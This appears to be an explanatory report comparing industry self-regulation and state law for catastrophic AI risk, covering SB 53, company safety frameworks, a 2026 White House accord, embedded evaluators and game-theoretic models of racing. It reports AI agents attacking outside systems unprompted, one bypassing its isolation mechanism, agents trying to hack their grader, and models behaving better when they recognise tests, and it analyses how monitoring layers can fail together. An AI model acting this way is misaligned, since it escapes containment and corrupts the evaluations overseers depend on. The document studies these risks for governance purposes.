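# Industry self-regulation and state regulation of catastrophic AI risk

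## Catastrophic AI risk and the ways to regulate it

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and have also written most of the rules for keeping those systems from causing a disaster. Industry self-regulation means that companies, alone or together, adopt such rules without a legal duty to do so. State regulation puts the duties into law, and a public authority can punish companies that breach them. Since 2023, governments and companies have tried both approaches and mixtures of the two. The debate over which can prevent the worst outcomes intensified in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at the US company OpenAI attacked outside computer systems without being asked to.

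### What makes a risk catastrophic

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass death or of damage on a very large scale, and the threshold for "very large" is a matter of choice. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written by a largely Chinese group of companies and institutes with some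 foreign experts, sets a much higher threshold. It reserves the word "catastrophic" for consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The two definitions differ far more in scale than in the routes to disaster they cover, so the same safety tests can serve both.

Those routes fall into two broad groups. The first is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The standard example is a novice who builds a biological weapon with a model's help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon.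 It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence ended in December 2025, before the OpenAI incident. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reported OpenAI's disclosure that the model that breached the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, nevertheless worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with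 the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's forecast, in an essay written to win support for a policy. The incident is firmer evidence that the behaviour exists, but it doesn't show that the behaviour will scale up on Amodei's timetable.

### Why prevention matters more than later punishment

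For most dangerous products, the law can wait until harm occurs and then make the manufacturer pay. If a boiler explodes, its manufacturer compensates the people it injured, which gives other manufacturers a reason to take care. This mechanism fails for catastrophic harm because payment cannot restore the dead and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Even a company valued at more than the damage it caused might be unable to pay. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. That valuation is the price investors put on future profits, and after a disaster causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, it would probably collapse well before the victims reached a court. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra, so the fear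 of damages gives it no further reason to take care.

Punishment can still help if it comes early enough to prevent the harm. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a safety test, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards. The World Internet Conference group similarly says that, for harm that is widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt) in advance, and keep the means to take control of a system or shut it down.

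Preventive rules have to rest on little evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Pre-release testing has also become less reliable, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Rule-makers therefore depend heavily on the people who know the systems best, nearly all of whom work for the AI companies.

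### The companies and what they know

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) listed the four biggest as Anthropic; OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs; and Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Meta also trains advanced models, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the models that the research organisation Epoch classed as notable in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

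Cost explains much of the concentration. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and specialist staff, so few universities or public bodies can make one to study. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep what they learn private, and outside testers often have limited access. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Even the people who train the models have a poor understanding of their inner workings.

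This imbalance of knowledge is an argument both for and against self-regulation. The people who run the tests can write rules that fit the technology and change them when a test reveals something new. But an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has followed its rules, and the company has a financial interest in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be permitted to police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing the plan for slowing down, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf and Amodei both write that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

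### Four positions on one scale

Regulatory arrangements differ in who writes the rule, who checks whether companies follow it and who can punish a breach. Those in use or under discussion fall into four categories, ranging from the least state involvement to the most.

| Position | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company | Its own staff, or an evaluator it invites | No public authority, as far as the policy itself goes |
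| An agreement among companies | The companies, sometimes with a government as host | The companies, or auditors they hire | The other members, through criticism or exclusion |
| Co-regulation | Industry writes or helps write it; the state approves or enforces it | An industry body, an auditor or a public agency | A public authority, or an industry body under its supervision |
| Mandatory regulation | A legislature or public agency | Public inspectors, or auditors whom the law requires | A public authority or a court |

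A company usually sets out its own policy in a safety framework, a published document that names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, an early critique from the Center for AI Safety, argued that companies can violate such policies without serious repercussions. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that this was too simple. A company that drops a promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and if it used the promise to sell a product or its shares, it may face claims for deceiving customers or investors. General law can therefore apply even at the first position on the scale, but only through what the company said about itself.

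Agreements among companies add peer pressure and help the companies share some knowledge. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Agreements to limit the pace of development are legally harder because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and Amodei accepts that some such agreements would need government support.

SB 53 is a working example of co-regulation. It requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework and then comply with it. The company chooses most of the framework's content, and the state can seek civil penalties if the company does not follow it. California's legislators explained in the statute's findings that the major developers had already made such voluntary frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

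Under mandatory regulation, the state decides the content of the rules as well. A clear example would be requiring developers to obtain a licence before training a model. The strictest form would be an outright ban on the most advanced systems, which US Senator Bernie Sanders has sought. The usual objection is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they should restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised this objection to the companies' own calls for restraint. According to Berkowitz, he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

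Some arrangements fit more than one row of the table. For example, an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 created a government review of frontier models before release but made participation voluntary for companies.

### A short chronology

- July 21, 2023: The Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and five days later four of the seven launched the Frontier Model Forum, as Ee and O’Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.
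- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, 16 technology companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, according to the Center for AI Safety.
- September 29, 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI safety, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, as the law firm Goodwin explained in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
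- January 1, 2026: SB 53 took effect.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed the order on voluntary review before release, the subject of PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).
- August 2, 2026: The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began, on the date given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei called for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the idea, Berkowitz reported.
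- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary agreement in whose title, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), "super intelligence" simply means AI.
- November 2026: Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and set beside them the steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

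### Five tests for comparing the measures

A one-page accord and a state law are hard to compare directly, but it is easier to compare them on coverage, precision, verification, penalties for breach and speed of revision.

Coverage concerns whom a measure binds. A voluntary agreement binds only those who join, and three of the seven companies in the 2023 commitments were missing from the Frontier Model Forum at its launch (Amazon and Meta joined the following year). A law can bind unwilling companies, but legislators have to decide which ones it covers. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. An earlier draft set this revenue threshold at $100 million, and according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's backers raised it to answer opponents. National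 borders also limit coverage. Amodei warned that if US companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead.

A precise rule lets a reader tell whether a company has broken it. In 2023 the seven companies promised to release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien observed that the announcement contained nothing on how a company should make that decision, so it is hard to imagine a deliberate release that would have broken the promise. SB 53 sets reporting deadlines that can be checked against the dates of events. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger.

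Usually, though, only the company knows the dates, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify what happened. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), complained that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. ARI was arguing against the law as a national model, so it had reason to stress the gaps, but the removal of the audit requirement is a matter of record. To help with verification, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way.

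The penalty for breach means what a company stands to lose by breaking a rule and who can impose that loss. Basu reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation. SB 53 carries civil penalties, which a company cannot avoid through better public relations. Their deterrent effect still depends on their size and the chance of detection.

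How quickly rules can be revised matters because the technology changes quickly. California's legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will send the Legislature recommendations once a year, and the definitions will stay the same until lawmakers act. The law lets a company rewrite its own safety framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company can therefore tighten a safeguard after a bad test result, but it can also drop one because a rival has pulled ahead.

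## What companies have promised and how the promises fit together

Most safety frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds.

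That last promise is strongly worded, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. The signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks. Most of what companies have promised since then, including outside audits and embedded evaluators, is meant to fix this weakness.

### From a threat to a decision

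A company begins with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, by what route, and with what help from the AI system. The company uses it to decide what to measure. For example, if laboratory technique is the main obstacle for a novice who wants to build a biological weapon, an AI system that answers textbook questions adds little danger, but one that can work out why an experiment failed may add a lot.

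The company then sets a capability threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The "Critical" threshold covers abilities that open entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover both misuse and models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for AI research.

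Companies then test their models, but the results are rarely conclusive. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested or that the testers failed to draw it out. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that it has warning before a model is likely to reach that level. Anthropic also took a precaution in May 2025, giving Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without waiting for a clear result.

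If a model has crossed the threshold, or might have, the company adds safeguards. Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without the classifiers, so a framework has to pair safeguards against misuse with security against theft.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold needs them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified them. The company leaders who make these decisions are also responsible for revenue, and they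 can change the framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

### Safety cases

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its safety depends on the safeguards around it, so a test score cannot show that it is safe. A safety case is meant to do that. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Google DeepMind's framework requires a review of such a case before the company launches a model that has reached a critical level.

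The main claim might be that releasing the model would not materially raise the chance of a novice carrying out an attack with a biological weapon. Three smaller claims could support it: the classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests, the company quickly finds and bans people who get past them, and thieves cannot take the weights. Expert attempts to break the classifiers would provide evidence for the first, and a record of past bans would provide evidence for the second. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately, which is much easier than arguing with a general statement that the company takes safety seriously.

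The main attraction of safety cases for catastrophic risk is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. Their weakness is that a well-organised argument can rest on bad evidence. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every claim that relies on the test results becomes doubtful. A company that writes, reviews and accepts its own safety case may not look very hard for that kind of flaw.

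### The four layers of the Accord

The safety frameworks are mostly about what a model can do. The Accord is mostly about how a company should organise its checks. It came after several signatories had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

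1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
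3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and other large companies have long used a similar arrangement for financial risk. It gives bad news more than one way to reach the top of the company. The layers determine who checks for danger, but each company decides in its own framework how much danger should stop a release, so two companies with all four layers could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

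The Accord says little about future law, only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations and that the companies commit to them regardless. Basu called this vague. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* nevertheless described the White House as weighing whether to give the framework legal force. In the same article, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended.

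Deutscher pointed out that the six companies already followed several of the Accord's practices. The independent auditor and the board committee look like the more useful additions, at least for companies that had neither. But an auditor needs a standard to audit against. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and Deutscher mentioned an existing one from the startup AIUC, which drew on advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. Corporate customers want reliable AI products, and auditing for reliability is reasonable, but it may miss rare disasters that mainly harm people other than those customers.

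Anthropic has taken the clearest action under the Accord since then. On October 15, it announced that outside evaluators had started work inside the company, and cited its signature of the Accord. According to Deutscher, Trump told reporters that the White House was considering a 10-person AI safety committee.

### Evaluators inside the company

Ordinary outside testers usually get a finished or nearly finished model for a limited time. They cannot see how the company trained it, which warnings staff raised or whether managers followed the safety framework. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that evaluators embedded in a company should check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. These evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement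 on safety* (2026). Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If a company says it has postponed a training run from November to January, an outsider can see only that no new model has appeared, while an evaluator with a company laptop can look at what the computers are doing.

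Anthropic named Faculty as its first partner on September 18. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also listed SecureBio as an evaluator and mentioned early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic chose access over full publication because some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

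How much the public learns depends on the publication terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the six-member METR team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explained that the company can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings. An early test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

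METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so at the top of the report. This protects readers by telling them what kind of evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the reasoning. That limit matters more than usual here because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain about it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, so the value of the arrangement depends on who METR is and who chose it.

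SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR fails this test because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where such personal relationships can disqualify an auditor.

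Gyges was writing in September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, and the November report supports only part of the criticism. The report opens with an account of what METR's host had removed, which an evaluator anxious to please that host would be unlikely to do. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor or decide which findings the supervisor may publish. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Its work has grown since then, but METR still has no legal power to make a company do anything.

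Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies have supplied it with access and with tokens for using their models. Accenture is a commercial firm whose business includes helping other companies adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers believing that AI is safe. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It has also acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Until these exist, each company will negotiate with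 evaluators it has chosen itself.

EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also ease the worry about how evaluators are selected, because a second evaluator could run the same test and see whether the first had been too lenient.

### What the companies tell one another

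When an evaluator finds a dangerous fault in one company's model, other models may share it. The Frontier Model Forum exists partly to pass on such knowledge. In March 2025, it announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and safeguards, attempts at malicious use, and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets past its classifiers, the others can test it on theirs before an attacker does.

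Companies have good reason to share this sort of discovery, since an attack that uses any AI model harms the whole industry's reputation. They have much less reason to share news of a capability advance, because explaining exactly how a model acquired a dangerous skill may also show rivals how to build a better model. Anthropic gave the same concern as its reason for redacting METR's report. The forum is therefore likely to work best for sharing weaknesses in safeguards and worst for early warnings about what the next generation of models will be able to do. Its membership also limits it, since xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not members of the forum when it announced the agreement. The regular meetings promised in the Accord could bring them into these discussions, though competition law limits what rivals may discuss.

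### What Anthropic did alone

In the second part of his essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei listed steps that needed no one else's agreement and that Anthropic had already taken or was about to take. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next generation of models, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic would use the time to improve the next model's alignment and better protect its weights, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, in contrast to OpenAI's training delay in September.

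Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, including several of the most senior capability leads. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. The staff transfers are better evidence of a change in priorities, because skilled researchers are scarce and moving them to safety work takes them away from capability work.

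Anthropic's waiting period drew the most criticism. Whenever the company finishes a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for any work on more capable successors. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. In the same essay, Amodei suggested that the law should initially set such a period at perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interpreted the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and said that Anthropic may lengthen it.

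In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates the total delay if six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while the longer period that Amodei recommends would give 360 to 540 days. Häggström admits that six generations is a guess and thinks it may be too many. Both totals also assume no progress during the waits, which is generous because the promise covers only the newest model, so staff and older models can continue the research. Häggström thinks a company on course for such an outcome should stop, whatever its rivals do.

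Amodei calls his theory of why a company would accept such burdens a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being in the lead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes the recruitment story but thinks the strategy isn't worth its drawbacks if even the best current practice is badly inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care.

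The evidence of imitation so far is mixed. Altman endorsed embedded evaluators within days of Amodei's proposal. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But the day before the two essays appeared, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. Self-improvement was helping a competitor catch up while Anthropic was trying to slow that practice down.

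### One threshold, followed to the end

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how the promises depend on one another. The company had decided in advance to treat AI dramatically speeding up its own research as a danger sign. That threshold was of little use without a way to measure the speed-up, which outsiders could not do without access to the company's staff and internal records. METR got that access and, according to The Straits Times's summary, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic said that it met its threshold.

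The earlier steps worked reasonably well, but the strength of the response still depended on one company's decision. METR could publish a conclusion but could not order a delay. Anthropic could, and within weeks it chose a 14-day wait. The voluntary measures provide no way to appeal for someone who thinks 14 days is too short.

OpenAI is a worse example. Basu writes that on the day the companies signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's board committee is designed for this situation, because it hears from the control teams and auditors as well as from the chief executive. It will help only if the warnings reach its members before the executives filter them, and if the members are willing to overrule the executives.

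### When four layers fail together

Defenders of layered systems often point out that each layer can be imperfect as long as the others catch what it misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the Accord's four layers misses 20% of dangerous failures. If the misses are independent, meaning that a failure that escapes one layer is no more likely to escape the next, the share that escapes all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

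Now suppose that 10% of failures escape every layer for one shared reason, while the other 90% face the same four independent checks as before. The total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0016 = 0.10144, or about 10.1%. Of 10,000 failures, 1,014 get through, more than 60 times as many. Strengthening the layers hardly helps:

| System | Failures that get through if all misses are independent | Failures that get through if 10% share a cause |
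|---|---|---|
| Four layers, each missing 20% | 0.16% | 10.14% |
| Five layers, each missing 20% | 0.03% | 10.03% |
| Four layers, each missing 10% | 0.01% | 10.01% |

Halving the shared cause, to 5% of failures, lowers the total for the original four layers to about 5.2%. A company in this position should therefore address what the layers have in common before adding another layer or improving the existing ones.

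The percentages are made up, but shared causes are easy to find. Of the Accord's four layers, only the internal controls have to monitor the model. The internal team and the outside auditor check those controls, and the board committee reads their reports. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the controls record a good result, and the other layers may only confirm that the company ran the test properly. An embedded evaluator could break this dependence by designing new tests, but not by just checking the paperwork.

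The layers may just as plausibly share management, since the same executives can hire the internal team, choose the auditor and decide how much each of them sees. They may also share a financial interest, because staff salaries, any auditors' fees and the value of directors' shares may all depend on the company's success. A delay that protects the public could therefore cost staff, auditors and directors money.

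The last likely cause is a shared outlook. People who trained together, work in the same building and read the same research tend to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Anthropic's choice of three different evaluators should help, since the staff of a large consultancy probably don't belong to the same social circle as METR's. But Anthropic selected all three, so the choice doesn't address the problem of common management.

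## What economic theory says about keeping a safety promise

Even a perfectly independent auditor can only report that a company has broken its safety promise. Whether the company keeps the promise depends largely on how much that costs. A company that delays a model for safety bears the cost of the delay, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

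### Two companies and one choice

Suppose two AI companies each choose between being careful and going fast. Being careful means testing fully and waiting for safeguards. The numbers below are each company's profits in one round, in arbitrary units.

| | Company B is careful | Company B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| Company A goes fast | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

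Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between going fast and being careful. If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 4 by going fast and 2 by being careful. A therefore earns 2 more by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* applies the term to AI companies' promises. When one company's cut in safety prompts the next company's cut, the result is a race to the bottom, which can happen even if no company is reckless or dishonest.

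*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future profits, the risk that a company's speed imposes on others, and the contest to be first. An agreement among rivals deals mainly with the contest. The profits in the table leave out harm to the public, so even two companies that cooperated perfectly could still choose less safety than the public would want.

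### When the game repeats

Real companies compete repeatedly, so a company that commits a breach now may lose profits later. Suppose both companies stay careful until one detects a breach by the other, after which both go fast permanently. Let q be the chance of detecting a breach in any round, and let d be the weight a company puts on profits one round later. If d is 0.8, a profit of 10 in the next round is worth 8 now.

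1. A breach earns the company 8 instead of 6, a gain of 2 in this round.
2. If the rival detects it, the company earns 4 instead of 6 in every later round. That loss of 2 per round is worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on today, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d).
3. Detection has probability q, so the expected loss is q × 2d/(1 − d).
4. Care pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain: q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2. This simplifies to qd ≥ 1 − d, and then to d ≥ 1/(1 + q).

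If detection is certain, d has to be at least 0.5. If the rival detects only one breach in four, d has to be at least 0.8. With no chance of detection, d would have to be 1, so any company that prefers money now to the same money later would break its promise.

The value of d depends on how likely the company thinks a next round is, as well as on its patience. A company that thinks there is a 30% chance of no next round, perhaps because another company may buy it, cannot have a d above 0.7. It would break its promise at a detection rate of one in four, however patient its managers were.

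The promise is weaker still if one company expects to win outright, because a rival it has left behind can no longer retaliate. If a breach has a chance w of putting the company permanently ahead, so that it earns 8 in every later round whether or not anyone detects the breach, the condition for keeping the promise becomes d ≥ 1/((1 − w)(1 + q)). With q at 0.25, a w of 0.2 raises the required d to 1, which no impatient company can meet. Even if detection is certain, the required d reaches 1 when w is 0.5. A promise that holds while the companies are evenly matched may therefore fail when one of them believes it is close to a decisive lead.

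AI companies that punish a cheat by speeding up their own development also expose the public to the risk that the promise was meant to reduce. In a price-fixing cartel, by contrast, members punish a cheat by starting a price war, which benefits customers.

### When disaster would ruin both companies

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the possibility of disaster to the two-company game. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to a maximum speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

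The outcome depends on how large that risk is. In one of their examples, lasting restraint is impossible if the effective hazard, a summary of the risk the firms would run by racing, is below 0.5. Above 1, racing by both firms is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms could settle into either restraint or racing, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs. If it advances at 90% of the maximum speed of development instead of 50%, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

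The middle range gives some support to the view that companies can slow down without a law. In that range, both firms would earn more if both paced than if both raced, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that briefly slows down while its rival always races ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Because this loss is small, a modest outside penalty or a credible agreement might be enough to change the leader's choice.

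Restraint is harder when firms see each other's progress only once a model is deployed, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider. In the middle range, such firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough, because a long delay lets a cheat build a large lead before its rival reacts. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who can see a model before its release.

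The model's most favourable assumption is that disaster ruins the companies. That may fit a loss of control over AI systems. It fits a biological attack less well, because an attack could kill thousands of people and leave every AI company in business, possibly including the one whose AI helped the attacker. The firms in the model also agree on the size of the risk. Real executives do not, and a company that wrongly believes the risk is low will race accordingly.

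### Adding a fine

A fine can change the choice even if the companies meet only once. Suppose that a regulator detects a breach with probability q and imposes a fine F. Against a careful rival, going fast earns 8 − qF on average, compared with 6 for being careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 4 − qF, compared with 2. In both cases, being careful earns at least as much as going fast if qF is at least 2.

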